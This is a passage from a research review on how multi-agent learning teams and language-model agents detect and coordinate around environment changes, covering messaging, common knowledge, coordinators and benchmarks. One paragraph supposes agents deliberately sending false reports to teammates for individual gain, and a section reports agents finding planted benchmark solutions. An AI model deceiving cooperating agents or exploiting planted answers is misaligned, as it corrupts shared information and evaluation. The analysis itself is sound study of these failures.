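| MAPPO, with centralized training | 2.54 | 2.45 (96%) | 1.31 (52%) |

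The combined messages gave the best result of the four decentralized methods in every column. Neither kind of message helped much alone, and surprise messages by themselves did slightly worse than no messages when the shelves moved. Lee and colleagues conclude that the team needs information about both how the environment has changed and which part of the change matters for the task.

The percentages support a more modest conclusion. The combined method was 0.35 deliveries ahead of the silent robots before the change, 0.25 ahead with extra goals and 0.11 ahead with the shelves moved. It also kept a slightly smaller share of its earlier performance than the silent robots did, so by the standard of group resilience it was no better. Its advantage already existed before the change, and the change reduced it. (The training figures are the best performance each method reached, while the later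 ones are averages, which lowers all the percentages and may explain why deliveries fell even with extra goals.)

The combined method also used a setting five times as high as the other three decentralized methods did for rewarding agents that vary their actions. Deliveries are rare and need long sequences of correct actions, so the extra exploration could account for some of the gain. Training the robots that don't communicate at the same setting would show how much of the gain comes from exploration.

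UES also needs no alarm, because agents send messages at every step whether or not anything has changed. Lee and colleagues did not measure how the messages responded to the new warehouses, and they left interpreting them to future work. As the prediction network learns the new environment, its errors shrink and the messages carry less information about the change. A robot that was out of range during the first few hundred steps after a change might therefore never receive the informative messages.

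### Bandwidth and larger teams

Two robots that send each other ten numbers put little load on a network. If 100 robots each sent ten numbers to all the others, each would have to process 990 numbers at every step, and the network would carry 99,000. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that broadcasting to everyone is infeasible in large teams and suggest that agents learn which messages deserve attention. In a journal version, Lee and co-authors present UES as suited to limited communication because it needs no centralized training, but that doesn't remove the load that broadcasting creates.

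Sharing a small fraction of experiences helps only up to a point. If each of 100 agents shares 10% of its experiences with all the others, each agent receives 9.9 experiences for every one of its own, so its own experiences make up only 9% of its data. If each agent shares 1%, its own experiences make up about half.

A sender could reduce communication further by considering who needs the message. Gerstgrasser and colleagues stress that the sender's surprise is only a proxy for how useful an experience is to the receiver. The proxy works when agents are interchangeable, but the researchers don't expect it to work when roles differ. For example, learning that a forklift no longer fits through a door is of little use to a small robot that still does. They consider using the receiver's value error instead, which would require either central training or a way for the sender to estimate that error.

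*Reasoning-Native Agentic Communication for 6G* (2026), a proposal for future mobile networks, takes this idea further. Each agent would model what its counterpart believes and send a message only if it predicted that their beliefs would otherwise diverge. If both robots were in A when it closed, robot 1 would send nothing, since robot 2 saw the same result. However, the sender's model of its teammate may be out of date after a change, so the sender might withhold a message the teammate needs.

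Agents can sometimes do without a communication channel. In *Wonder Wins Ways*, Pan, Liu and Wang (2025) treat a peer's novel behaviour as information about the task in teams that can't exchange messages. A taxi that sees several others avoid a street has some reason to avoid it too, though it can't tell whether they met a roadblock or had passengers elsewhere.

### Mistaken and misleading messages

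An environment change can break the communication code that agents would use to report it, as recolouring the landmarks did in Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's speaker–listener task. Learned symbols, such as those in the self-centred and group-centred protocols, are vulnerable to this. Broadcasting transitions avoids the problem because their format is fixed in advance.

Surprise can also come from a broken sensor. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) found that the surprise of a single agent's learned model grew in proportion to the noise added to its observations. The paper uses this to make the agent stop relying on a sensor whose readings are abnormally surprising. In a team that broadcasts surprise, the robot with the worst sensor would report the most surprise. Receivers could treat surprise reported everywhere by one robot as a probable sensor fault, and reports from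 several robots about the same passage as better evidence that it is closed.

Even a working sensor can produce irrelevant reports. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World* (2026) raised a video model's prediction error by changing the colours in a simulated scene without changing anything physical. If someone repainted the warehouse shelves, UES robots that could see colour might send strong surprise messages about a change that didn't affect their work. They would have to compensate through the half of the message that they learn from rewards.

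The network can also lose or corrupt messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, proposes a model of such losses that helps agents distinguish damaged messages from intact ones. Damage matters most when agents learn from messages as if the reported experience were their own. Suppose both robots earn 10 a round in A, but a transmission fault changes the reward in each of robot 1's messages to 0. Each round, robot 2 learns from its own reward and then from the message, with a step size of 0.1. After seven rounds, its estimate for A has fallen to 5.94, and it leaves for B even though it has earned 10 on every trip to A.

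Messages can discourage teammates from reporting what they know. *s$^3$* (2026) trained teams of language-model agents to pool numbers they each held. Early in training, 37–42% of agents interrupted by a teammate's message during their first turn never sent their own number, compared with 11–13% of the others. Slower agents are more likely to be interrupted, so the message may not be the whole cause. But if a first report of surprise had this effect, a team that waits for several independent reports might never receive them.

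Agents might also deceive each other deliberately, a risk that Shraga and colleagues exclude by considering only non-adversarial changes. Agents that earn individual rewards may have a motive to lie. In an example from Keren and colleagues, passengers pay each taxi directly. A taxi could report an open street as blocked to keep the passengers there for itself. Once a false experience is in the receiver's replay buffer, the receiver can't distinguish it from real ones unless it has stored the sender's name with each entry. If its own trips contradict a taxi's reports, it could then delete everything that taxi sent.

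## Coordination when agents notice a change at different times

A taxi that hears about a blocked road can take another street at once, whatever the other taxis do. The two robots can't respond to a closed passage so independently, because B pays only if both of them use it. If robot 1 notices the closure and moves to B alone, they still earn 0, and their reward rises to 6 only when robot 2 follows. If the robots notice after T₁ and T₂ rounds, the delay costs them

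6 · max(T₁, T₂)

compared with moving at once. A better detector for the robot that is already faster saves nothing.

A false alarm reduces the reward more when only one robot acts on it than when both do. While A is open, a robot that leaves for B by mistake cuts the reward from 10 to 0 each round until it returns. If both robots made the mistake together, they would still earn 6 a round in B and lose only 4.

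Even a correct alarm can do harm if the change is an improvement. Suppose A reopens while both robots are using B. The first robot to notice and move to A gives up 6 a round until its partner arrives, and to the partner, its departure looks like a false alarm.

### A fast learner and a slow one

This problem can arise even when the robots have no explicit change detector. Suppose both are Q-learners that always take the passage with the higher estimated value and never explore. Robot 1 has a step size of 0.1, and robot 2 has one of 0.01. When passage A closes, both robots value A at 10 and B at 6.

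| Round | Robot 1's estimates for A and B | Robot 1 takes | Robot 2's estimates for A and B | Robot 2 takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 6 | A | 10 and 6 | A | 0 |
| 6 | 5.90 and 6 | B | 9.51 and 6 | A | 0 |
| 7 | 5.90 and 5.40 | A | 9.41 and 6 | A | 0 |
| 8 | 5.31 and 5.40 | B | 9.32 and 6 | A | 0 |
| 52 | 0.52 and 0.53 | B | 5.99 and 6 | B | 6 |

Robot 1 tries B in round 6, finds nobody there and lowers its estimate for B. A then looks better again, so robot 1 returns to A, gets nothing and goes back to B. It alternates between the two for 46 rounds. By the time robot 2 first tries B, robot 1's estimate for B has fallen from 6 to 0.53, although B has not changed. By then the pair has forgone 306 in reward, the same amount two slow learners would have.

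The robots meet in round 52 only because robot 1 happens to visit B in even rounds. If robot 2's estimate for A had started at 10.1, it would have moved in round 53, when robot 1 was in A. Robot 2 would then have begun to alternate too, one step out of phase, and the two would never have met in B. If each robot explored by taking its less preferred passage once in 20 rounds, they would meet after about ten rounds on average.

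Losing the estimate does more harm when robot 1 has an alternative to A and B. Suppose there is also a charging bay, and robot 1 knows that parking there earns the pair 1 a round. By round 41 its estimates for A and B are both below 1, so it moves to the bay. Robot 2 reaches B in round 54 and finds it empty, and without exploration, robot 1 never tries B again.

Researchers knew about this weakness of independent learners long before they studied unexpected change. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a shadowed equilibrium, in which an action looks poor unless the other agent also takes it often enough. The paper finds that central critics, networks that can score the agents' joint actions during centralized training, don't make cooperation any easier to learn in their present form. Each agent's policy still learns from an average over what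 its partner does, so on average it gets the same training signal as it would from its own critic.

In other games, moving alone leads to a larger loss. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses the climbing game, in which two agents each have three actions and share one payoff. Their best joint choice pays 11, and another stable one pays 7. If a change made the first choice worthless, the agents would want to move to the second, but if either moved there alone, the payoff would be −30. They can avoid this loss if the first agent switches to a cautious action (payoff 0), the second agent then switches to its new action (6), and the first agent switches to its new action last (7).

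### Waiting for the last detector

If each member of a team detects a change separately and the new convention needs all of them, the team waits for the slowest. Suppose the detection delays are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 rounds. With n agents still unaware, the next detection takes 20/n rounds on average, the one after that 20/(n − 1), and so on until the last agent needs a full 20. The expected wait is therefore

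20 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

| Agents | Expected wait for the last detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 46 |
| 10 | 59 |
| 100 | 104 |

This is only an illustration. Agents that share rewards usually have correlated delays, which shortens the wait. Delays can also be far more unequal than the formula assumes. If robot 1 needs 20 rounds on average to notice the change and robot 2, which seldom visits the passage, needs 200, the expected wait is about 202 rounds. Halving robot 1's delay would shorten the wait by little more than one round, while halving robot 2's would shorten it by almost 100. A team decision made with a fusion rule can end the wait earlier, but only if it reaches every agent.

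When the change is an improvement, the time between the first and last detection also matters. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a game for n agents in which a risky action gives the team a reward of n if everyone takes it, but 0 if only some do. If nobody takes it, the team gets n/2. In a team of ten, the agents might be getting 5 a round from the safe actions when a change first makes the risky action worth 10. With the delays above, the first agent switches after 2 rounds on average and the last after 59. The team gets nothing for the 57 rounds in between, about 283 less than if no one had switched. It then needs another 57 rounds at the new rate to make up the loss.

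### Three things the team needs

Agents can switch to a new convention together only if each knows that a change has happened and all choose the same convention. Each may also need to know that the others know, so that it doesn't switch alone.

A team can fail when one agent knows something its teammates don't. Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists such failures from military training exercises in 1995 and 1996, when his simulated helicopter pilots relied on coordination plans written in advance. One company commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. Another pilot shot down an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to avoid but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

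Tambe proposed a general rule for teams instead of more special-case plans. The rule comes from the theory of joint intentions, which *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) states formally. An agent that privately concludes that a joint goal is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant must make that conclusion a mutual belief of the whole team. Tambe's system, STEAM, also weighs the overhead of each message against the risk of poor coordination. Under the rule, the commander would have had to announce its withdrawal, but the rule can't help when a scout crashes before it can send anything.

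Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguish several levels of knowledge in a group of agents: someone knows a fact, everyone knows it, or everyone knows that everyone knows it. A fact is common knowledge if this chain continues without end.

Their main example is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formulated in 1978. Two generals will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But now B won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, and so on. No number of messages is enough. If some number were, the sender of the last one would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. The receiver would therefore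 have to attack even if it hadn't, so the last message would be unnecessary. Removing messages one by one leaves a plan that works with no messages, which is impossible. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes this as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

*Common knowledge revisited* summarises the general result in two theorems. The first is that any correct solution would require the attack to be common knowledge whenever it happens. The second is that, when messengers are unreliable, any protocol that prevents one side from attacking alone also prevents both from attacking together.

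The two robots can manage with less, because their goal is a high average reward, which allows some risk. Suppose robot 1 knows that A has reopened. It sends "A from the next round" and goes there, and robot 2 follows if it receives the message. If one message in ten is lost, robot 1's move earns 9 on average in that round, compared with 6 if both stay in B. If splitting up gave a reward of −30, as it can in the climbing game, the average would be 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 30 = 6, no better than staying in B. Sending the message twice would raise this to 9.6 if losses are independent. After a closure, a robot that is certain A has closed loses nothing by going to B and waiting there, because it would earn 0 in either passage. The Q-learner in the example doesn't wait in B because it treats an empty passage as evidence that the passage is worthless.

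Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of common knowledge that real networks can achieve. If a broadcast always reaches everyone within a known interval, the agents can act within that interval of one another. If their clocks are synchronized, a message can specify the time to act. For example, robots whose messages always arrive within three rounds could agree in round 97 to move in round 100. Both methods need guaranteed delivery. Halpern and Moses prove that without it, the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will too.

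The robots can easily choose a new convention because only B remains. Suppose there were also a passage C, which gives a reward of 6 if both take it. Two robots that fully understand the situation but each choose at random between B and C would take two rounds on average to match. Ten robots that all had to match would take 512 rounds on average. They could avoid this with a rule such as "take the first open passage in alphabetical order", but somebody has to choose the rule before the change.

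Such a rule is harder to provide for the speaker and listener in Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's experiments, where the landmarks changed colour. Even if both agents knew about the change, they would still have to agree on a new code. Three new colours and three messages allow six one-to-one codes, so two independent guesses would match one time in six.

Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that recognising a new situation isn't enough. They gave MAPPO agents a component that infers from recent experience which opponent strategy they face, but it only slightly narrowed the gap between the teams' win rates against familiar and unfamiliar strategies. We can't tell from win rates alone whether the agents inferred the strategy badly, or inferred it well but lacked a joint response.

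### Changes that don't require a joint move

A team can also react too readily to changes that only some members experience. Suppose two agents must use the same option and aim to maximize their average reward. The value of the current option rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for agent 1 and falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for agent 2. Both have detected a real change, but the average is still 0.7, so they should keep the current option if the alternative yields 0.5.

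In *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits*, Peng (2026) presents an algorithm that distinguishes local changes from changes in the best common option. At regular intervals, all agents try every option equally often and average their new results with equal weight. They switch only if the comparison shows that the best common option has changed. The agents then synchronise for as long as a message needs to reach everyone. Peng proves that local changes that cancel out don't add to the algorithm's regret, whereas methods that reset after enough local changes can keep incurring regret from them.

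Real switches still cause large losses of reward. On a network built for the proof, the loss per switch under any algorithm of this kind grows with the number of agents, the number of rounds a message needs to cross the network, and the difference in reward. In Peng's model, though, an agent's reward doesn't depend on what the others choose. If one of the robots has already moved, they earn nothing until the message arrives, so their loss could be larger.

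Joint decisions also increase the reward lost while checking for a change. *A Black-box Approach for Non-stationary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compares testing by one learner with testing in a game. To test whether an option that was worse by D has become the best, a single learner needs about 1/D² trials. Each trial loses D in reward, so the total loss is about 1/D. In a game, one player's trial can leave the others far from their best responses, and each trial may then lose a fixed amount of reward however small D is. The total loss can therefore reach 1/D², which for D = 0.1 is 100 instead of 10.

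Changes are also harder to detect when several conventions work. A team might check for a change by briefly restarting learning and comparing the result with what it earned before. But two robots that relearn from scratch may settle on B while A is open, and the fall from 10 to 6 would wrongly suggest that the building had changed. Jiang and colleagues avoid some of these problems by assuming that all players follow one algorithm, as drivers would if they all obeyed the same navigation app.

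### The recoverability gap

The navigation app gives its drivers a common source of instructions while they are on the road. Agents with centralized training and decentralized execution have no such source once training ends. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position* (a different group from the designers of UES), call this absence the recoverability gap. Their argument has four premises:

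1. In a tightly coupled team, the right action for one agent depends on what the others do and on conditions that affect the whole team.
2. These conditions change after training, and the new assignment of roles may depend on facts that no single agent observes.
3. During decentralized execution, each agent's behaviour depends only on its policy and its own observations. Two situations that look the same to an agent will therefore produce the same behaviour.
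4. More training can improve how an agent uses its observations, but it can't supply information that never reaches the agent.

They conclude that a team without a channel at execution can't reliably realign after such a change, however well it was trained.

The last two premises are hard to dispute. The weakest assumption is that agents can't observe what they need, because an agent can draw on past observations as well as current ones. If the robots can see their rewards, training could give both of them the rule "after three zeros in a row, go to B and stay there". They would then move in the same round without communicating. Lee and colleagues concede that decentralized policies may be enough where local observations reveal the state of the team. The gap therefore affects only some changes, such as a new assignment that exists only in an operator's system, or a closed passage that one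 robot sees and the other doesn't.

A game in which N agents each choose one of N lanes illustrates the gap. Each agent alone in its lane adds 1 to the team's reward, and each agent that shares a lane subtracts c. If the agents are identical and cannot tell themselves apart, their best symmetric equilibrium is to choose lanes at random. With four agents, each is then alone only 42% of the time. At c = 1, the team averages about −0.6 per step, compared with 4 if a coordinator assigns the lanes. As the team grows, the chance that an agent shares its lane approaches 63%.

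The researchers acknowledge that numbering the agents would solve this version, because agent 1 could always take lane 1. They therefore also test a version in which the correct assignment changes every 25 steps of a 200-step episode. Four agents have already learned to carry out any lane assignment. A coordinator sees the current assignment and sends each agent its lane every k steps, and the agents follow the last signal until the next one arrives.

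Recovery time grew in proportion to k, the number of steps between the coordinator's signals. If a change is equally likely to occur at any step between two signals, the agents work with an outdated assignment for (k − 1)/2 steps on average, or 4.5 steps when k = 10. When k exceeds 25, the coordinator misses some assignments. At k = 50, it would send four signals for eight assignments, and the agents would spend half the episode in the wrong lanes.

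These results follow almost directly from the design. The coordinator is shown each new assignment, so the experiment tests the channel but not the detection of changes. The comparison team without a coordinator lacks both the channel and the information, so the difference between the teams shows how valuable it is to know the assignment. If the coordinator first needed 18 steps to detect each change, as CUSUM did for the drop from 90% to 50%, the team would use an outdated assignment for at least 18 of every 25 steps, even with a signal at every step. A better test would give the coordinator only delayed and noisy reports from the agents. Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with learning when to send a signal.

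### Signalling only when the plan is out of date

*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a central coordinator that has to decide when to replace its plan. A language model writes a sequence of actions for every agent in a single call. The plan can include waiting steps, so that one agent continues only after another has reached a certain point. A small neural network, the staleness detector, then monitors the objects and agents that the remaining plan depends on. When it flags the plan as outdated, the language model writes a new one.

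The tests included the battle game Honor of Kings and a simulated kitchen in which dropped items, scattered ingredients or displaced cooks could disrupt the plan. The table shows the share of tasks that the fully trained system completed.

| When the coordinator replans | Kitchen with disruptions | Kitchen without disruptions | Honor of Kings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No staleness detector | 82.3% | 96.0% | 71.4% |
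| Fixed schedule, more frequent | 23.5% | 17.6% | 73.0% |
| Fixed schedule, less frequent | 23.5% | 29.4% | 77.1% |
| When the staleness detector triggers | 94.1% | 96.0% | 86.3% |

In the kitchen, needless replanning was far worse than never checking the plan. You et al. explain that it kept interrupting the cooks partway through sequences of actions. A fixed schedule did not cause this harm in Honor of Kings, so the risk depends on the task.

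The evidence for the detector itself is weaker. The percentages and error margins for the disrupted kitchen fit only 17 episodes per condition, which would mean 16 successes with the detector and 14 without it. For a version trained without the final stage, they fit 97 episodes per condition, which would mean 86 successes with the detector and 79 without it. All the differences favour the detector, including those in Honor of Kings, but the kitchen results could be due to chance.

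Waiting steps solve part of the robots' problem, since robot 1 could wait at a junction until robot 2 was ready to enter B with it. But they also allow agents to be stranded waiting for a crashed teammate, as Tambe's helicopters were. SyncPlan looks for deadlocks by searching for cycles of agents that are waiting for each other. This search would miss a crashed scout, which isn't waiting for anyone, so the staleness detector would have to detect the crash.

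### The case for decentralized execution

A coordinator is most useful when no agent can receive any reward until all of them have responded to the change. Suppose ten agents have detection delays with a mean of 20 rounds, and each receives a reward of 1 per round once it has noticed the change, regardless of the others. Together they lose an average of 200 in reward because of the delays. If no agent received any reward until all ten had noticed, they would lose about 590. A coordinator that informed every agent at once would therefore save much less reward in the first case, and might not justify its overhead.

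In the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, some kitchens need only one cook, while a "forced coordination" setting ensures that each cook lacks access to some part of the process. In larger kitchens with this setting, the cooks more often failed to find a working way to hand over ingredients. A coordinator might help them after a change, but only if they had already learned to carry out its instructions.

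A coordinator also takes time to collect information, decide and send its signals. In one disrupted kitchen with a ring-shaped layout, SyncPlan took 8.8 seconds of running time and completed 88.3% of tasks. Agents with no central planner, trained by reinforcement learning with a varied population of partners, took 0.26 seconds and completed 96.2%. SyncPlan did slightly better than these agents in the other two disrupted layouts. Players in this game normally see the whole kitchen, so the game lacks the hidden information that the recoverability gap depends on.

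A team that relies on one coordinator has a single point of failure. When Lee and colleagues removed the coordinator, the agents kept following the last signal they had received, and in one setting the team's total reward fell from 670 to 432. Teams that had received frequent signals lost the largest share of their reward. Frequent signals shorten recovery after a change but make losing the coordinator more damaging. A faulty or hostile coordinator could do more damage than a missing one because it can misdirect every agent at once, and Lee and colleagues offer no protection against this.

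They recommend a coordinator mainly for teams that a central system already monitors. In many warehouses, for example, such a system assigns orders and routes while each robot controls its own movements. If the connection fails, a robot can keep following its last instruction or return to a policy that needs none. In the two-robot example, the better fallback depends on whether passage A has closed. If it has, a robot that follows its old instruction earns nothing. If A is open and only the connection has failed, the pair keeps earning 10 a round as long as neither robot leaves.

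## Language-model agents that see a change and do not act on it

An agent that keeps following an outdated plan may have no evidence of a change, or it may have the evidence and not act on it. These cases are hard to tell apart in most learning agents because value estimates and network weights don't show in readable form what the agent noticed. Language-model agents leave a readable record. A large language model reads a text description of its situation, often writes out some reasoning, and chooses an action. The program then adds the result to the text and repeats the cycle.

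Many of these models learn to use tools partly through reinforcement learning, and the agents increasingly share environments, as the cooks in SyncPlan's kitchen do. Their weights usually stay fixed during a task, so they don't have the slowly updated value estimates that delay a Q-learner's response to change. They can adapt only through the text in their context.

A language-model agent has to complete four steps to respond suitably to a change. Suppose it controls robot 1 and passage A closes. First, it has to encounter evidence, such as a line in its log reporting that it could not enter. Second, it has to recognise that something has changed. Third, it has to explain the change by working out whether A has closed or robot 2 is blocking the way. Fourth, it has to act on the explanation by going to B. If it fails at any step, it stays in A and the reward is the same, but the log can show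 which step failed.

The first four studies below tested agents working alone.

### Planted solutions

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, hid complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks and recorded whether agents used them. The paper defines environmental curiosity as the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday tasks such as email, it was a command whose help text read "returns the complete solution to this task". The table gives the range across three models.

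| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

Opening the file was enough to count as use. The widest gap was in AppWorld, where the model gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%.

A planted solution tests whether an unexpected observation can alter an agent's plan. It is not an environment change, however, because it is there from the start and the agent can finish the task without it.

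Engländer and colleagues checked whether some agents noticed the solution but chose not to use it, perhaps because they saw a ready-made answer as a trap or as cheating. They had the language model GLM-4.7 classify what two agents, one running on gpt-oss-120b and the other on GLM-4.7 itself, wrote in the three turns after each discovery, in runs where the agents didn't use the solution. GLM-4.7 found no case of an agent rejecting the solution as suspicious. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. In more than 96% of these SWE-Bench runs, they never mentioned the solution. In Terminal-Bench, the gpt-oss-120b agent mentioned it in half of these runs, usually without planning to do anything with it.

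Open refusal was therefore rare, but restraint could also be a trained habit that never appears in the written reasoning. Two further tests on Terminal-Bench are consistent with either inattention or restraint. Asking gpt-oss-120b at the moment of discovery whether anything it had seen was relevant raised use from 37% to 53%. Telling it in the task to run the file raised use to 95%. The reminder would help an inattentive agent, but a restrained agent could treat the instruction as permission. More reasoning also raised use on Terminal-Bench, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. The researchers count this as evidence against deliberate avoidance. In AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every setting.

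### One broken assumption

An agent has no reason to hold back from noticing that a folder has become read-only. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built tests around obstacles of this kind using a pipeline called AGNI, short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection. It works in four steps:

1. A capable model attempts a command-line task several times until at least one run succeeds.
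2. A second model lists the unstated assumptions behind the runs, for example that the agent can write to a certain folder.
3. The pipeline alters the environment so that one assumption fails, but leaves the instruction and the grading unchanged.
4. It keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and the capable model succeeds at least once.

The agent isn't told about the alteration, which is in place from the start of the run. The test therefore measures how an agent copes with wrong expectations rather than with rules that change during the run. The table gives average success rates for seven models.

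| Task set | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

AGNI selects alterations that break a known solution, so these gaps don't show how often ordinary software changes would stop an agent. The records of individual runs are more informative, and the next table summarizes them for two models on the altered Endless Terminals tasks.

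| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was unusual | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models recognised the change equally often, but Grok-4.20 failed to explain it in almost a third of those runs. Weaker models also tended to retry an approach that had already failed. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it built the tasks and judged which step each run had reached.

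When the instruction described the change, the agents recovered 72% of the gap on average, so most of the loss came from having to work out what had changed. The rest of the loss remained even when the agents knew what had changed.

### Rules that change partway through

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules during the task. In each episode, an agent in a role such as a financial or medical decision-maker chooses among four actions, and a hidden rule determines which is best. The agent can test cases of its own design before deciding on a batch of real ones. At some point, without notice, a new factor replaces one of the rule's factors, and the effect of another reverses.

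On the accuracy scale, random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100. Six of the eight models had learned enough before the change for their scores to drop. Those scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

The agents also had to state which factors mattered and in what direction, once just before the change and again at the end. The two assessments were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. These agents had received feedback on their falling rewards, so they had some evidence of a change.

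An agent may give an identical assessment without having ignored this evidence, because if it never identified the affected factors, it had no correct belief about them to revise. When Wang and colleagues forced the agents to run more tests, the average number of different cases they tried rose from 34 to 54, but accuracy fell by two points, possibly because the agents chose uninformative cases. The agents also found reversals harder to recognise than replacements. In 17.7% of episodes they identified the replacement in full but missed the reversal, and in 4.1% they did the opposite.

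Telling an agent about a change doesn't guarantee success either. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a grid game in which an agent had to collect three keys and leave through a door. Conditions shifted every 25 steps, and the agent's event log recorded these shifts. None of the five models succeeded in more than half of the episodes at any grid size. But the agents also faced a narrow view, false readings and spreading hazards, so the shifts may not have been the main cause of failure.

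### A partner that changes its task

When an agent works with a partner, its plan can become outdated before anything fails. Suppose a cook is on its way to wash plates because its partner is boiling rice. If the partner switches to washing the plates, the cook should do something else, even though nothing prevents it from continuing. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "belief–action gap" for cases where an agent has a correct belief about its partner but continues with a plan that no longer fits.

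Their system, BayesBeliefAgent, uses a language model to choose among skills, which are tasks of several steps such as washing a plate. An ordinary program carries out the chosen skill. A separate statistical module observes the partner's actions and maintains a belief b in each skill ψ that the partner might be using:

b(ψ) ∝ prior(ψ) × Π P(action | ψ)

The prior for each skill depends on how many times the partner seems to have completed it earlier in the episode, with one added so that no skill starts at zero. The product covers the partner's actions since its last completed skill, up to ten steps. The module has no access to the partner's policy, so it uses its own controller to estimate how likely each action would be under each skill.

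Before updating this belief, the agent checks whether the partner's recent actions contradict it. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its partner is preparing rice and 10% sure that it is washing plates. The partner then picks up a dirty plate, an action with a probability of 0.03 under "rice" and 0.5 under "washing". The agent tests the action against "rice", its best guess so far, and finds a contradiction because 0.03 is below the threshold of 0.04. It then updates its belief, and "washing" rises to 65%. If it had updated first, it would have tested the action against "washing" and found no contradiction, because 0.5 is above the threshold.

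A contradiction alone does not interrupt the agent's plan. The following conditions must also hold:

- The same skill has been the best guess for at least three updates.
- The agent's belief in that skill is at least 65%.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill of its own.
- The waiting period of six steps after the previous interruption has ended.

The language model then receives the updated belief and chooses a new skill.

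These conditions keep the agent from replanning at every odd movement, but they can miss a change when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the partner takes two actions that each have a probability of 0.25 under "rice" and 0.8 under "washing". Their joint probability under "rice" is 0.06, which is above the threshold, so the agent does not interrupt its plan. Yet its belief in "washing" rises from 10% to 53% and becomes its best guess. The agent now has the right belief but does not act on it, which is the failure the method is meant to prevent.

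The threshold can also produce false contradictions. The formula, as written in the paper, multiplies the probabilities of several actions, so ten ordinary actions with a probability of 0.7 each have a product of about 0.03 and count as a contradiction.

### What the kitchen tests found

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players make burritos. They used three kitchens, called Open, Ring and Forced Coordination. The 12 partners were trained with reinforcement learning to prefer certain tasks, such as plating or chopping. Their policies stayed fixed, so a partner that moved from rice to plates had not made the kind of policy switch that DriftER and OPS-DeMo are designed to detect.

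The table compares BayesBeliefAgent with an agent that doesn't interrupt its skills when its partner changes tasks. The gap is the share of decisions in which the agent chose or continued an unsuitable skill, out of those where it had correctly estimated its partner's skill.

| Measure, without → with interruptions | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate of the partner's skill | 78% → 79% | 71% → 71% | 60% → 61% |
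| Belief–action gap | 41% → 20% | 38% → 28% | 47% → 42% |
| Suitable skill within three steps of a contradiction | 39% → 66% | 43% → 54% | 26% → 31% |
| Same skill as the partner | 30% → 15% | 30% → 23% | 41% → 37% |

The agents estimated their partners' skills about equally well, so better beliefs don't explain the smaller gap. The paper identifies the comparison agent as ProAgent, an earlier language-model planner, but the differences in the gap exactly match those the paper reports elsewhere for BayesBeliefAgent with its interruptions switched off. If the figures come from that version, the comparison measures only the effect of interrupting, but if they come from ProAgent, other differences between the two systems may have contributed.

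The next table gives the average reward in Open and Ring, with replans per episode in parentheses. One alternative replanned on a fixed schedule, and the other used a second language model to determine when to replan.

| Kitchen and partners' preferred tasks | Interruptions off | BayesBeliefAgent | Fixed schedule | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plates | 1,190 | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43) | 1,480 (119) |
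| Open, cooking | 263 | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15) | 403 (34) |
| Open, ingredients | 1,110 | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51) | 1,400 (98) |
| Ring, plates | 566 | 663 (1.6) | 695 (67) | 721 (97) |
| Ring, cooking | 264 | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76) | 201 (111) |
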